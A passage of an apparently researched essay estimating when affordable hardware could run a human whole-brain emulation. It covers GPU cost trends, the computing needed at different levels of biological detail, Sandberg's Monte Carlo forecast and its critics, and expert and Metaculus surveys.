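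Emulation might also attract money for reasons of its own. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the economic impact of copyable brains could be immense, and they listed back-up copies and "digital immortality" among the possible benefits. A billionaire who hoped to survive as an emulation wouldn't decide whether to fund the work by comparing an emulation's hourly cost with a salary.

The price would matter to most buyers, because an emulation that costs $59,000 an hour is 590 times as expensive as a person paid $100 an hour. Closing that gap would take about 23 years if costs fall at the 32-bit GPU rate, or 39 years if they fall only as fast as memory prices. An AI company could also earn money by running AI models on the same chips. If a large model needs 8 to 16 GPUs, the fleet could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies. A company that lent the fleet to an emulation project would give up that income, even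 if it had already paid for the hardware.

Competition for chips also raises the price for outsiders. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis compared trying to rent a cluster in 2026 to trying to buy drugs. By late November the shortage had partly eased. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply, although EconoTimes' figures for the same period show rents rising for three of four Nvidia models. A collapse in AI spending could leave researchers with plenty of cheap second-hand GPUs. It would probably also reduce investment in better chips, so a project would pay less for hardware at the start but see it improve more slowly afterwards.

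On balance, $30 billion is a poor default budget for a forecast. No funder has proposed spending close to that much on an emulation, and buying the machine would make little sense before there was a brain scan to run on it. The scan itself would probably cost billions. Time on a shared supercomputer is a much safer assumption for a first demonstration, because researchers already get it.

If budgets jump, the most likely reason is a successful emulation of a smaller animal, and the cost of computers shouldn't prevent one. The fairly simple mouse emulation that Zanichelli and colleagues describe needs one to two terabytes of memory, which two to four H100 servers could provide. They would cost between $0.5 million and $1.3 million, which the field can afford now. If a mouse emulation worked and kept the animal's memories, funders would have a much stronger reason to pay for a human one, and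 the budget might grow by several factors of ten within a few years instead of rising smoothly.

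## How the assumed level of detail moves the date

Every date so far depends on an assumed computing requirement, which is the least certain number in the formula. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of it run from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOPS, a range of 15 orders of magnitude, while the budgets forecasters assume, from $1,000 to $1 billion, span only six.

### What a tenfold disagreement costs

Suppose two forecasters agree about everything except the requirement, which one puts at C₁ and the other at C₂. Their starting price and budget cancel out, and their dates differ by

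T₂ − T₁ = D · log₁₀(C₂ / C₁)

Each factor of ten between them is worth D years. The slower hardware improves, the more years the same disagreement about biology is worth.

An electrophysiological model needs 10²² FLOPS, 10,000 times as much computing as a spiking network, which needs 10¹⁸. The four tenfold improvements between them take about 15 years if D is 3.7, about 25 years at the Roadmap's commodity rate of 6.36, and 40 years if D is 10. The slowest of these rates is realistic, since Epoch AI measured a D of 9.8 years for the best-value GPU of each month.

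The table shows when $1 million would buy the processing power each model needs. The projections start from the RTX 5090 at its October 2026 price, and the dates are rounded down to whole years. The five-compartment model is a newer estimate, explained below.

| Model | FLOPS | D = 3.7 | D = 6.36 | D = 8.17 | D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | 2034 | 2039 | 2042 | 2046 |
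| Five-compartment model | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2038 | 2046 | 2052 | 2057 |
| Electrophysiology | 10²² | 2048 | 2064 | 2075 | 2086 |
| Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 2059 | 2083 | 2099 | 2116 |
| Proteome | 10²⁶ | 2063 | 2090 | 2108 | 2126 |
| Distribution of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 2078 | 2115 | 2140 | 2166 |

The projected date for a metabolome model is 25 years later than for a spiking network if hardware progress is fast, and 70 years later if it is slow. A forecaster who expects slow progress therefore needs to be much more certain about how much biological detail an emulation requires.

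Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that a tenfold error in the computing requirement shifts the date by only about five years, which was a fair average for their two growth rates. At the 2006–2021 GPU rate, the shift is eight years, and the error may well be larger than tenfold. If the estimates for the number of items, the operations per update and the updates per second are all ten times too low, the projected date is about 25 years too early. Independent errors would partly cancel, but three errors of around one order of magnitude each still typically combine to about 1.7 orders, or 14 years. The five-year figure also covers only errors in estimating the computation needed at a chosen level of detail. Choosing spiking networks when emulation needs electrophysiology is a 10,000-fold error.

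The electrophysiological figure may be ten times too high. Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied 10¹⁵ compartments by 1,000 operations and 10,000 updates per second. But their table gives the 1,000 operations as a rate per millisecond, the same unit as Izhikevich's figure of 1,200 for the Hodgkin–Huxley model. Multiplying by 1,000 milliseconds per second instead of 10,000 updates gives 10²¹, which would move the date from 2075 to 2067 at the GPU rate. The table above uses the printed 10²², as later writers have.

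### Why a level's name does not fix its cost

In their chapter on hardware, Zanichelli and colleagues consider two reference models of a brain. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, whose voltage drifts back towards rest between inputs. Simulating each neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, so 86 billion neurons need at most about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS.

The synapses in this model follow an alpha function, so each spike causes a response that rises and fades smoothly instead of an instant jump. Updating 170 trillion synapses ten thousand times a second takes 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS, even at one operation per update. That is 500 times the computation required for the neurons and close to the Roadmap's figure for a spiking network.

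The more detailed model has five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments per neuron and the Tsodyks–Markram synapses described earlier, and it needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS. It belongs at the electrophysiology level because it models ion channels in each compartment, but it needs only about 1/700 of the computing the Roadmap gives for that level.

Most of the difference comes from how the two estimates treat a synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed about one electrical compartment per synapse, each requiring a full Hodgkin–Huxley calculation. Zanichelli and colleagues use only 430 billion compartments, over 2,000 times fewer, and model each synapse separately with three variables that change over time.

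| | Roadmap, electrophysiology | Five-compartment model, synapses only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 10¹⁵ compartments | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses | 5.9 |
| Operations per update | 1,000 | 8 | 125 |
| Updates per second | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| FLOPS | 10²² | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | about 735 |

Both estimates use the same time step, so it explains none of the gap. At the GPU rate, the fewer operations per update bring the date forward by 17 years and the lower synapse count by six. The neurons' own compartments add 2% to the newer total. They take about 70 operations per update. If the Roadmap's 1,000 operations are really per millisecond, its figure becomes 100 per update, which is close to that.

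Zanichelli and colleagues warn that highly detailed neurons could need hundreds of compartments. Using 230 per neuron would therefore only double this model's total computation, delaying the projected date by two and a half years. The same change would raise the total about 40-fold in an event-driven simulation, which has already removed most of the computation for synapses.

Even one project can give different figures for the same animal. A web summary of the report *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that emulating a mouse brain takes 5 to 10 petaFLOPS. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a companion guide by the project's leader, Schons, gives 0.1 petaFLOPS, the figure used earlier for a fairly simple mouse emulation. Both sources give the same memory requirement of one to two terabytes. Schons allows up to 4 million operations per second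 for each neuron, about what a five-compartment neuron needs without its synapses, so the lower figure probably leaves the synapses out. If the higher figure is right, the two to four H100 servers with enough memory for a mouse emulation would run it several times slower than real time, even at peak speed.

The estimates for chemical models are even less certain. For the metabolome, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that each chemical in each compartment needs 1,000 operations per update, as many as the compartment's whole electrical state, and 10,000 updates per second. Some reactions in neurons are that fast, but gene expression takes minutes to hours, and they note that it could use longer time steps. If one update per second were enough for everything in the proteome model, its requirement would fall from 10²⁶ to 10²² FLOPS. Fast reactions rule out a reduction that large, but a program that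 updated only those reactions at full speed could achieve a good part of it.

### What experts have thought sufficient

Participants in the 2007 Oxford workshop took an informal poll on the resolution an emulation would need. Sandberg and Bostrom report that the consensus appeared to be levels 4 to 6, from spiking networks to the metabolome. Two people were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought some elements from levels 8 and 9, which cover protein complexes, might be necessary at first, though mature emulations could run mostly at levels 4 and 5.

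Fiala, whose scale the Roadmap adapts, thought that capturing what is specific to an individual brain would take at least level 4, while others put the minimum at level 5. Fiala expected that fully accounting for the effects of ion channels, chemical signals inside the cell and random synaptic failures would probably take level 6 or finer.

The Roadmap names only 13 participants in this poll, including the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Toby Ord as well as neuroscientists. Their consensus spans seven tenfold steps, or 57 years at the GPU rate, so it rules out the extremes but leaves the date very uncertain.

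Researchers have not reached agreement since then. In *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?* (2023), Andregg suggested that the computing may be less of a challenge than people assume, especially if simulating the brain's circuits is enough. Schons has a more demanding standard. His "biologically faithful" emulation, which he places between levels 5 and 7, has multi-compartment neurons, connections that grow and disappear, and interacting neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how neurons respond).

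The Roadmap estimates that those levels require 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOPS. At the GPU rate, a $1 billion project could buy the lowest amount in 2050 and the highest in 2083. Schons's optimistic projection for a human emulation is the late 2040s, and he expects AI and general computing trends to provide the hardware. That works at the low end of his range, or if the five-compartment model gives a better estimate of the processing required. At the high end, his project would have to wait decades for the computers.

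A first emulation may also need more detail than later ones, because researchers who do not yet know what they can leave out have to include anything that might matter. Sandberg and Bostrom raised this possibility. The requirement would then be higher for a scientific demonstration than for the cheap copies that follow, so a forecast for one cannot reuse the other's number.

### Reasons to expect less detail, and more

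The best evidence for models that need little computing is that simple equations reproduce spiking well. In the comparison by Izhikevich that Sandberg and Bostrom reprint, the Hodgkin–Huxley model reproduces 19 biological features of neurons and needs 1,200 operations per millisecond, while Izhikevich's two-variable model reproduces 21 and needs only 13. But if synapses account for 98% of a model's computing, simplifying the neurons hardly changes the projected date.

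Dendrites might also need fewer compartments than their shape suggests. The Roadmap cites a review by Herz and colleagues, which concluded that models with a few compartments can perform most of the computations known to matter biologically. The possible exception was some nonlinear processing in dendrites, where inputs have a greater effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Researchers have linked about 200 chemicals to changes in synaptic strength, but many may be redundant, doing the same few basic jobs, such as starting a change and maintaining it. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it very likely that a handful of variables per synapse would cover most of what experimenters observe.

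Long-term plasticity, the lasting change in synapses that underlies memory, is the main reason to expect a higher requirement. Neither of the newer reference models includes it. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that an emulation without synaptic change would probably be "a severely confused mind", unable to form new memories. Models of plasticity range from rules that track only a synapse's current strength to signalling networks with more than 30 substances.

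How much computation a detailed rule adds depends on how often the computer has to apply it. At the five-compartment model's rate of 8 operations for three variables, 30 more variables would take 80 operations per update. Updating them ten thousand times a second would add 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPS and delay the date by eight or nine years at the GPU rate. Updating them a hundred times a second would add only 10% to the total and delay the date by a few months. Real signalling equations may need more operations per variable, but simulating slow chemistry does not have to add much computation.

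Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that every form of plasticity could be reduced this way. Lasting changes in neurons require changes in gene expression, and they did not know whether a model could leave out the gene network. A synapse also contains so few molecules of some kinds that chance affects its chemistry, and average concentrations may describe it poorly. A model that followed individual ion channels and enzymes would need time steps 10 to 1,000 times shorter. The shorter steps would add 8 to 25 years, and tracking the extra items would add more.

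Chemicals that spread through the fluid between cells seem to be less of a problem than the Roadmap implies. A simulation could model them by dividing the whole brain into small cubes. Sandberg and Bostrom put the number of cubes at 1.4 × 10¹⁸ if each is 10 micrometres wide, which would be over a thousand times their number of electrical compartments. But their formula, 1.4 × 10⁻³ cubic metres divided by the volume of one cube, gives 1.4 × 10¹², a million times fewer. A grid of that size would add well under 1% to the Roadmap's electrophysiological requirement, assuming a cube needs no more computing resources than a compartment.

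### Experiments that could narrow the range

Researchers could largely settle how much detail an emulation needs by building a model with more detail than they think necessary and then simplifying it. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution. If merging compartments or removing a chemical makes no noticeable difference to the model's activity and behaviour, later models can leave that detail out. The gold standard first has to match a real animal, though, because otherwise researchers would learn only which parts of a wrong model are redundant.

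Zanichelli and colleagues recommend using this "detail-first" approach in the worm *C. elegans*, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, and collecting recordings, wiring and molecular data from the same individuals. Each species suits a different part of the question.

The worm has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. With optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off, an experimenter could in principle stimulate each neuron and measure how the others respond. A model that had the right wiring but got these responses wrong would be missing something about the cells or their chemistry. So far the best recordings cover about half the worm's neurons, and one analysis suggests that highly predictive models trained on recordings alone would need almost ten times the existing data. Most worm neurons signal with graded voltages instead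 of spikes, so studying the worm can reveal little about how precisely a human emulation must time its spikes.

Zebrafish larvae are transparent and have about 100,000 neurons, whose spikes resemble those in humans. A benchmark called ZAPBench tests whether a model can predict the next 30 seconds of activity in over 70,000 neurons of one fish from the previous ten seconds. Researchers are reconstructing the fish's wiring. When they finish, they can check how much the wiring improves the predictions, and then whether more realistic model neurons improve them further. But ZAPBench samples activity only once a second, which is far too slow to detect individual spikes, so it could show that slow chemical signals matter but not whether a model needs time steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

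Fruit flies provide some of the best evidence that models with simple neurons can predict a lot about how a brain works. A model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, with more than 127,000 simple spiking neurons wired like a real fly's, correctly predicted parts of the circuits for feeding and grooming. Those behaviours need little learning, but flies also learn, court and fight, so researchers could test at what point the simple model fails. The main obstacle is that existing methods can record only about 1% of a fly's neurons at once with single-cell resolution.

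Schons estimates that a faithful emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons would take three to eight years and about $100 million. Most of the money would pay for 50 whole-brain recordings with neuron stimulation and for wiring diagrams of the same animals. Researchers could then withhold parts of the data and see how much worse the model became. If the project showed that the five-compartment model is enough and the Roadmap's electrophysiological estimate is far too high, the $1 million hardware date would be 23 years earlier at the GPU rate.

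The results from flies would not transfer perfectly to humans. If a fly emulation failed without detailed chemistry, a human one would probably need it too, because the two species share much of their basic cell biology. A fly emulation that worked with simple neuron models would be weaker evidence about humans, since mammalian neurons are larger and more complex, and human memories must last for decades. Schons's budget also gives no figure for experiments on the growth and pruning of connections or on the feedback between neuromodulators, because he considered their cost too uncertain to guess. The project could therefore establish how many compartments a neuron model needs without establishing how much computing learning requires.

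## Probability distributions over emulation dates

A forecaster who is unsure whether an emulation needs 10¹⁸ or 10²⁵ FLOPS can assign probabilities to the inputs and calculate how probable each hardware date is, but can't justify giving a single date. The simplest version of this calculation takes a few lines of arithmetic, though the best-known one used 100,000 computer runs.

### A distribution by hand

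Suppose price-performance grows tenfold every five years and only the emulation's computing requirement and the budget are uncertain. The wait is five years for each tenfold step between the computing power the budget buys today and the requirement. Let the requirement have a standard deviation of 3 steps, which for a bell-shaped distribution puts about two-thirds of the probability within 3 steps of the average. Let the budget range from $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. This distribution is flat and three steps wide, so its standard deviation is 3/√12, or 0.87 steps.

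Independent uncertainties combine by adding their squares:

√(3² + 0.87²) ≈ 3.12 steps, and 3.12 × 5 years ≈ 16 years

Uncertainty about the budget adds almost nothing to the spread of dates. With the budget known exactly, the standard deviation would still be 15 years, whereas halving the uncertainty about the computing requirement would cut it to about 9. Slower hardware progress stretches the whole distribution. At the 2006–2021 GPU rate of 8.17 years per tenfold gain in performance per dollar, the same inputs give a standard deviation of more than 25 years.

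Uncertainty about D makes the distribution lopsided. Suppose an emulation is six steps away and the best guess for growth is 0.2 steps a year (D = 5), but the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1 higher or 0.1 lower. The wait is 30 years at the best guess, 20 at the higher rate and 60 at the lower rate, so equal errors in the growth rate bring the date forward by 10 years or delay it by 30. At 0.05 steps a year the wait is 120 years, and at zero the hardware never arrives. Even a small chance of very late dates can make the average much later than the typical date, so forecasters usually report the median, the date with half the probability on each side.

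The distribution can also have several peaks, because levels of detail are separate options with large gaps between them. Given the October 2026 price of an RTX 5090, D = 5 and the same range of budgets, a spiking network becomes affordable between now and 2036, depending on the budget, and an electrophysiological model between 2041 and 2056. Neither level gives a date from 2037 to 2040 at any of these budgets, so a forecaster undecided between the two would have a distribution with two peaks and no probability in those years. The median might still fall there, in years the forecaster considers impossible.

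### Sandberg's simulation

In 2014 Sandberg ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which generated 100,000 scenarios by drawing a random value for every uncertain input and calculating the result each time.

Each scenario starts by drawing a level of detail at random. Sandberg centred the draw near detailed electrophysiology, following the 2007 workshop poll, with a spread of about one level. If the draw is bell-shaped, centred on electrophysiology (level 5) and rounded to the nearest level, it gives electrophysiology 38% of the time, and spiking networks and the metabolome 24% each. With the Roadmap's figures, the computing requirement then has a standard deviation of about 3.1 orders of magnitude, close to the hand calculation. The budget comes from the same range as above.

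For the hardware, Sandberg used Koh and Magee's historical data on computer performance per dollar. In each scenario, the program randomly draws as many points as the dataset contains, allowing repeats, and fits a curve to them. Each draw repeats some points and omits others, so the curve differs somewhat between scenarios.

The curves are S-shaped, because Sandberg reasoned that physical limits must eventually slow growth. If M(t) is the speed a dollar buys in year t, an S-curve for its logarithm has the form

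log₁₀ M(t) = a + b / (1 + e^(−c(t − m)))

The curve starts near a, climbs fastest in year m and levels off at a + b. The constant c sets how sharply it climbs. The hardware date is the year in which M(t) times the budget reaches the requirement. If the curve levels off too low to meet the requirement, the scenario has no hardware date.

Scanning and neuroscience share a starting date, when small exploratory scans give way to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains. Sandberg made this date equally likely to fall at any time in the following 30 years. Scanning then takes ten years on average, with a standard deviation of ten, and the program turns negative durations into positive ones. He chose a ten-year average because the Human Genome Project took about that long. He thought neuroscience was the hardest part to predict and gave it a standard deviation of 30 years.

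Emulation arrives only when the last of the three technologies is ready, so its date is later than the separate forecasts might suggest. If the technologies are independent and each has an even chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three are ready by then is only one in eight.

Sandberg published results for three versions of the hardware curve. The second uses an older dataset by Nordhaus, and the third replaces the S-curves with pure exponentials.

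| | S-curves, Koh and Magee data | S-curves, Nordhaus data | Pure exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of arrivals | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 | 2101–2129 |
| Arrival before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% | |
| Hardware never good enough | 20% | 51% | 0% |
| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% | usually |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% | |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% | |

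The dates leave out every scenario in which the hardware never becomes good enough, so the second column looks more optimistic than it is. With the Nordhaus data, half of the successful scenarios produce an emulation by 2059, but only 49% of all scenarios succeed, so the chance of an emulation by 2059 is about 24%, and the overall probability never reaches 50%. With the Koh and Magee data, it reaches 40% in 2064 and 50% in about 2072. The Nordhaus data gives the earlier median but is more pessimistic, because its low ceilings remove many of the scenarios that would otherwise have produced an emulation late.

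The program also recorded how many emulations $1 million could run when the first one arrived, which Sandberg called the overshoot. When hardware is the last obstacle, the overshoot is between 0.001 and 1, because the project can only just afford one emulation. When scanning or neuroscience is last, computers have had time to get cheaper. The overshoot is then usually below 1,000, but in a quarter of cases it exceeds several billion. These cases combine a surprisingly simple brain with a very late breakthrough, and Sandberg wasn't sure how seriously to take them.

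Most of the scenarios also need much more energy than a biological brain, and a few need more than the world's electricity production at the time. Including the cost of that energy in the model would delay the early scenarios most, since efficiency improves with time.

### Why removing the ceiling delays the date

Switching from S-curves to exponentials delays the median emulation date by half a century, even though exponential growth never levels off and so would be expected to bring emulation sooner.

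Sandberg's explanation is that the two kinds of curve fit recent data differently. In the data, price-performance grew faster after 2000 than over the whole period. An S-curve can bend to fit both the slow early growth and the fast recent growth, and it then continues the fast growth for decades before levelling off. Because a straight line has only one slope, it underestimates the price-performance of recent computers and projects future growth at the slower long-run rate.

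The choice of curve also affects which scenarios count toward the median. Under the S-curves, a scenario that requires a lot of detail on a small budget often fails, so the median excludes it. An exponential eventually meets every requirement, so the same scenario succeeds, perhaps in 2150, and makes the median later.

The S-curves rely heavily on growth that has since slowed. Their median in 2100 is 7.7 × 10²⁰ MIPS (millions of instructions per second) per dollar. If one instruction counts as one floating-point operation, the RTX 5090 offered about 1.1 × 10⁴ MIPS per dollar at its October 2026 price. Reaching the 2100 median from there would take nearly 17 tenfold improvements in 73 years, or one every 4.3 years. Epoch AI's GPU data show a tenfold improvement every 8.2 years.

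The top of the range is worse. In 5% of scenarios, a dollar in 2100 buys more than 3 × 10⁴⁶ MIPS. Sandberg's footnote gives a physical limit of about 10⁵⁰ bits per second for a kilogram of matter. Even if each instruction handled only one bit, a dollar would have to buy 300 kilograms of computer running at that limit. An S-curve always has a ceiling, but fitting the curve to past prices can put that ceiling higher than physics allows. These scenarios pass the requirement long before 2100, so this has little effect on the arrival dates, but it inflates the overshoots.

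### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, who had encouraged Sandberg to build the model, criticised its Nordhaus version on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In that version, the cost of computing approaches a permanent floor by about 2040. Hanson accepted that physical quantities have limits and that progress can slow, but he found it very hard to believe that costs would soon stop falling forever at a level far above the cost of biological brains, which themselves seem far from optimised. He also objected to the fixed budgets, arguing that if the money available for a project never grows, the economy has presumably stopped growing too.

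One reader replied in the Overcoming Bias comments that using proteins may always be cheaper than calculating what they do. An emulator has to compute the chemistry that happens naturally in a brain. This is a good argument against very detailed emulations but a weak one against spiking networks, which don't model proteins. The 51% failure rate combines all levels of detail, so some of those failures may be realistic even if Hanson is right about the floor.

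Another commenter suggested improving the curve by following the slow growth before 1940 and the fast growth since with a third growth rate, drawn at random from a range of plausible values. Sandberg tried curves made of several exponential pieces and found that a piece lying entirely in the future can have any slope without worsening the fit to the data. He thought experts might estimate the ceiling instead, though he wasn't sure how far to trust them.

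The exponential appendix answers the objection to the floor, since no scenario fails for lack of hardware, but not the objection to fixed funding. If budgets grew by 2% a year, roughly in line with a rich economy, they would grow only about sevenfold over a century, and the exponential median would move from 2115 to about 2110. Under a permanent floor, a project that was short by a factor of a thousand would have enough money after about 350 years of such growth. Emulation would then be a few centuries away instead of impossible, which supports Hanson's point but hardly changes the outlook for anyone planning for this century.

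### A possible error in the units

Slow growth may not fully explain the exponential median. The published figures allow a rough check.

The middle half of the arrival dates under exponential growth spans 28 years, which implies a standard deviation of about 21 years if the distribution is bell-shaped. The computing requirement and the budget have a combined standard deviation of about 3.3 orders of magnitude. Dividing 21 by 3.3 gives roughly 6.3 years per tenfold improvement in hardware price-performance, close to the Roadmap's rate for commodity hardware. At that pace, price-performance would improve tenfold 16 times in the 101 years from 2014 to 2115.

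That is nine steps too many. By the Roadmap's commodity formula, the median budget of $32 million was only seven steps short of an electrophysiological emulation in 2014, which would put the median date at around 2058. A straight line that runs below recent prices could account for two or three of the extra steps, but hardly for all nine.

Sandberg's comment on feasibility suggests where the rest might come from. He wrote that an emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10²⁷ MIPS, "roughly proteome level simulations". But 10²⁷ MIPS is 10³³ instructions per second, and the Roadmap puts the proteome level at 10²⁶ FLOPS. If the program compared requirements in FLOPS with hardware in MIPS, it made every requirement a million times, or six steps, too high.

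The failure rates give mixed evidence. With the median budget, electrophysiology needs about 3 × 10⁸ MIPS per dollar. The Nordhaus curves have a median of 6.4 × 10⁸ in 2100, so about half the scenarios should fail. In fact 51% do, and that version seems fine. In the Koh and Magee version, 95% of the curves pass 1.3 × 10⁹ by 2100, yet 20% of scenarios fail, more than expected. Sandberg added the Koh and Magee data and the exponential fits in version 1.2 of the paper, and could have introduced a mistake then.

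A more innocent explanation is possible. The Roadmap converts between instructions and floating-point operations with a power law, and extending that law to such large numbers would raise the requirements by several steps. Only inspecting the program could show which explanation is right. The 2115 date is therefore weak evidence that emulation is a century away, and the share of scenarios limited by hardware may be lower than 56%.

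### Testing the rest of the design

Running 100,000 scenarios reduces the random error in a probability near 50% to under 0.2 percentage points, but it does not make the output accurate. Replacing one dataset with another changed the failure rate by 31 percentage points. Sandberg warned readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt" because the model mainly combines his own guesses.

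The results also assume that emulation is possible in principle. If brains aren't computable, or if no scan can capture what matters, emulation will never arrive. Sandberg thought nobody could estimate the probability that emulation is impossible, so he left it out. A reader who puts that probability at 30% would need to multiply all the model's probabilities by 0.7.

Apart from the shared starting date for scanning and neuroscience, the program draws the inputs independently, though they probably move together. A convincing emulation of a mouse would attract money for both computers and scanners, and Sandberg noted that better scans would speed up neuroscience. Such links make the latest of the three dates earlier on average, because one technology is less likely to lag far behind the others. They also make extreme outcomes more common, because good or bad luck tends to affect all three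 technologies at once.

Leaving out memory matters mainly in the quarter or so of scenarios that use spiking networks, where memory is likely to become affordable last.

Another weakness of resampling the data is that it assumes the future will follow a certain kind of curve and measures only how well the data determine that curve. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, instead modeled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's change is a steady trend plus a random shock whose effect is permanent. They then forecast the costs of 53 technologies from past dates, using only the data available at those dates, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

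In their basic model, a forecast τ years ahead has two sources of error. The yearly shocks accumulate, and the forecaster has estimated the trend from a limited number of past changes, m. If K is the standard deviation of a yearly shock, the standard deviation of the forecast is

K · √(τ + τ²/m)

With an illustrative K of 0.1 tenfold steps, 15 years of data and a forecast 40 years ahead, the formula gives an error of 1.2 steps, or about ten years at the GPU rate. The second term under the root is more than twice the first, so most of the error comes from having too short a record. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks also tend to persist from one year to the next, which makes the errors larger.

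They cite several studies in which error ranges based on how well a curve fits its own data turned out too narrow. This is a fair criticism of Sandberg's exponentials, because straight lines fitted to resampled data differ very little. Sandberg himself remarked how sharply the probability rises from very low to high around 2115. The criticism doesn't apply to his S-curves, whose 90% range in 2100 spans 37 orders of magnitude.

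### The inputs in 2026

More than a decade of evidence would change most of the inputs. The five-compartment model of 2025 needs nearly three orders of magnitude less computing than the Roadmap's electrophysiological model, which is a reason to lower the central estimate of the computing requirement. But the newer model leaves out long-term learning, so the spread should stay about as wide. The budget range still looks sensible for a purchase, but its upper end should probably rise to allow for time on a shared supercomputer or a company with budgets as large as those for AI. The hardware curves should use the slower growth rate in the GPU data and include a separate condition for memory.

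Sandberg allowed an industrial effort to scan a human brain to start in any year up to 2044, with an average of 2029. No such effort has begun, and ruling out the years that have passed moves the average start to about 2035. Ten years for scanning also looks short, since the McGovern Institute, a neuroscience centre at MIT, reports estimates of 10 to 15 years for mapping a mouse brain. There is little reason to narrow the range for neuroscience.

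The table shows what the newer hardware figures imply for a budget of $32 million, the median of Sandberg's range. The calculation starts from the October 2026 price of an RTX 5090, includes only the cost of the cards, and assumes they run at peak speed. The decade times come from trends in recent AI chips, trends in GPUs from 2006 to 2021, and Bergal's slower estimate for 32-bit arithmetic.

| Requirement | D = 5.8 years | D = 8.17 years | D = 14.7 years |
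|---|---|---|---|
| Five-compartment model (1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS) | 2036 | 2039 | 2050 |
| Electrophysiology (10²² FLOPS) | 2052 | 2063 | 2092 |
| Metabolome (10²⁵ FLOPS) | 2070 | 2087 | 2136 |

If all nine combinations are equally likely, the median is 2063 and the average is about 2070. The earliest date is 27 years before the median and the latest is 73 years after it, the same long late tail as in the calculation by hand. The median almost matches Sandberg's 2064 only by coincidence, because his figure includes scanning and neuroscience and this one doesn't. The equal weights are another guess. Someone confident in the five-compartment model would use only the top row and conclude that the hardware will probably be ready by about 2040.

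### What experts and crowds expect

There were few other models like Sandberg's at the time. In *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2013) considered four scenarios for the period up to 2063 and judged one with emulation the most likely, but they did not calculate a probability distribution. The two factors they found most uncertain, which did not include computing power, were tiny probes for recording inside a living brain and whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive.

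Later forecasts mostly come from asking people. The neuroscientists surveyed for *What are memories made of?* in 2024 gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated various animals. The table gives the median answer to each question.

| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (a worm) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
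| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These neuroscientists' estimates are much more pessimistic than Sandberg's S-curves. The median respondent gives a human emulation a 10% chance by 2075, while the Koh and Magee version gives it more than 50%, even counting the failures. The survey set a demanding standard, since the emulation's behaviour had to be indistinguishable from the original's. Its later answer options were also coarse, with none between 2095 and 2125. Only 7% of the invited conference attendees and 12% of the invited memory researchers responded, but the invitation didn't mention emulation, so enthusiasts had no special reason to take part. The table understates the disagreement because it gives only the median answers, not how widely the respondents differed.

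Metaculus, a website where volunteers make probability forecasts, gives an earlier median and a far wider range. In Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), the median from 173 forecasters was November 2073. The middle half of the probability runs from January 2042 to 2207, a span of 165 years, compared with 27 in Sandberg's main version. Such a wide range gives planners little guidance, but it may more accurately reflect what anyone knows.

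Schons is more optimistic in *Building Brains on a Computer*. He expects the first human emulation in the late 2040s, but that date depends on researchers first emulating a brain with under a million neurons. He allows another 20 to 50 years for error, which extends the range to the end of the century. He also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so his date is for something easier than copying one person.

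All these estimates depend partly on how AI develops, which Sandberg's model leaves out. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that AI will match people's general abilities within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. Even with such AI, the memo estimates that emulation would take at least six months, and more realistically over a year, because staining, slicing and testing brain tissue takes time. Schons is more sceptical that AI will speed up a process with so many physical steps. If the memo is right, the distribution should have an early peak shortly after advanced AI arrives and a later one for the case where AI progress stalls or nobody uses it for emulation.

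Forecasters on Metaculus seem to give the early hump little weight. On the question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?*, 49 people gave a median probability of 1.5%, with AGI meaning AI with human-level general abilities. That is hard to reconcile with the other question's 25% chance of emulation by early 2042, unless AGI is also many years away. The two questions attracted different and fairly small groups, so the mismatch may only mean that few people have compared them.

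Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts which kind of computer system would be the first to have subjective experience. The median probability was 15% for a brain simulation and 50% for a machine-learning system, even though the experts thought brain simulations were more likely to be capable of experience at all. Some pointed to earlier brain-simulation projects that had missed their goals, and to funding that now goes to AI. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously.

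In Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* (2019), 41 forecasters also estimated the cost of running the first emulation for one subjective hour. Their median was about $7,200, and the middle half of the distribution ran from $110 to $368,000. Renting 20,000 H100s for an hour cost $59,000 in November 2026, well inside that range. If that cost fell at the 32-bit GPU rate, it would reach the forecasters' median in about seven and a half years. The forecasters gave a nearly 9% probability to a cost of more than $1 billion an hour.

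## Sufficient hardware and a working emulation are two different things

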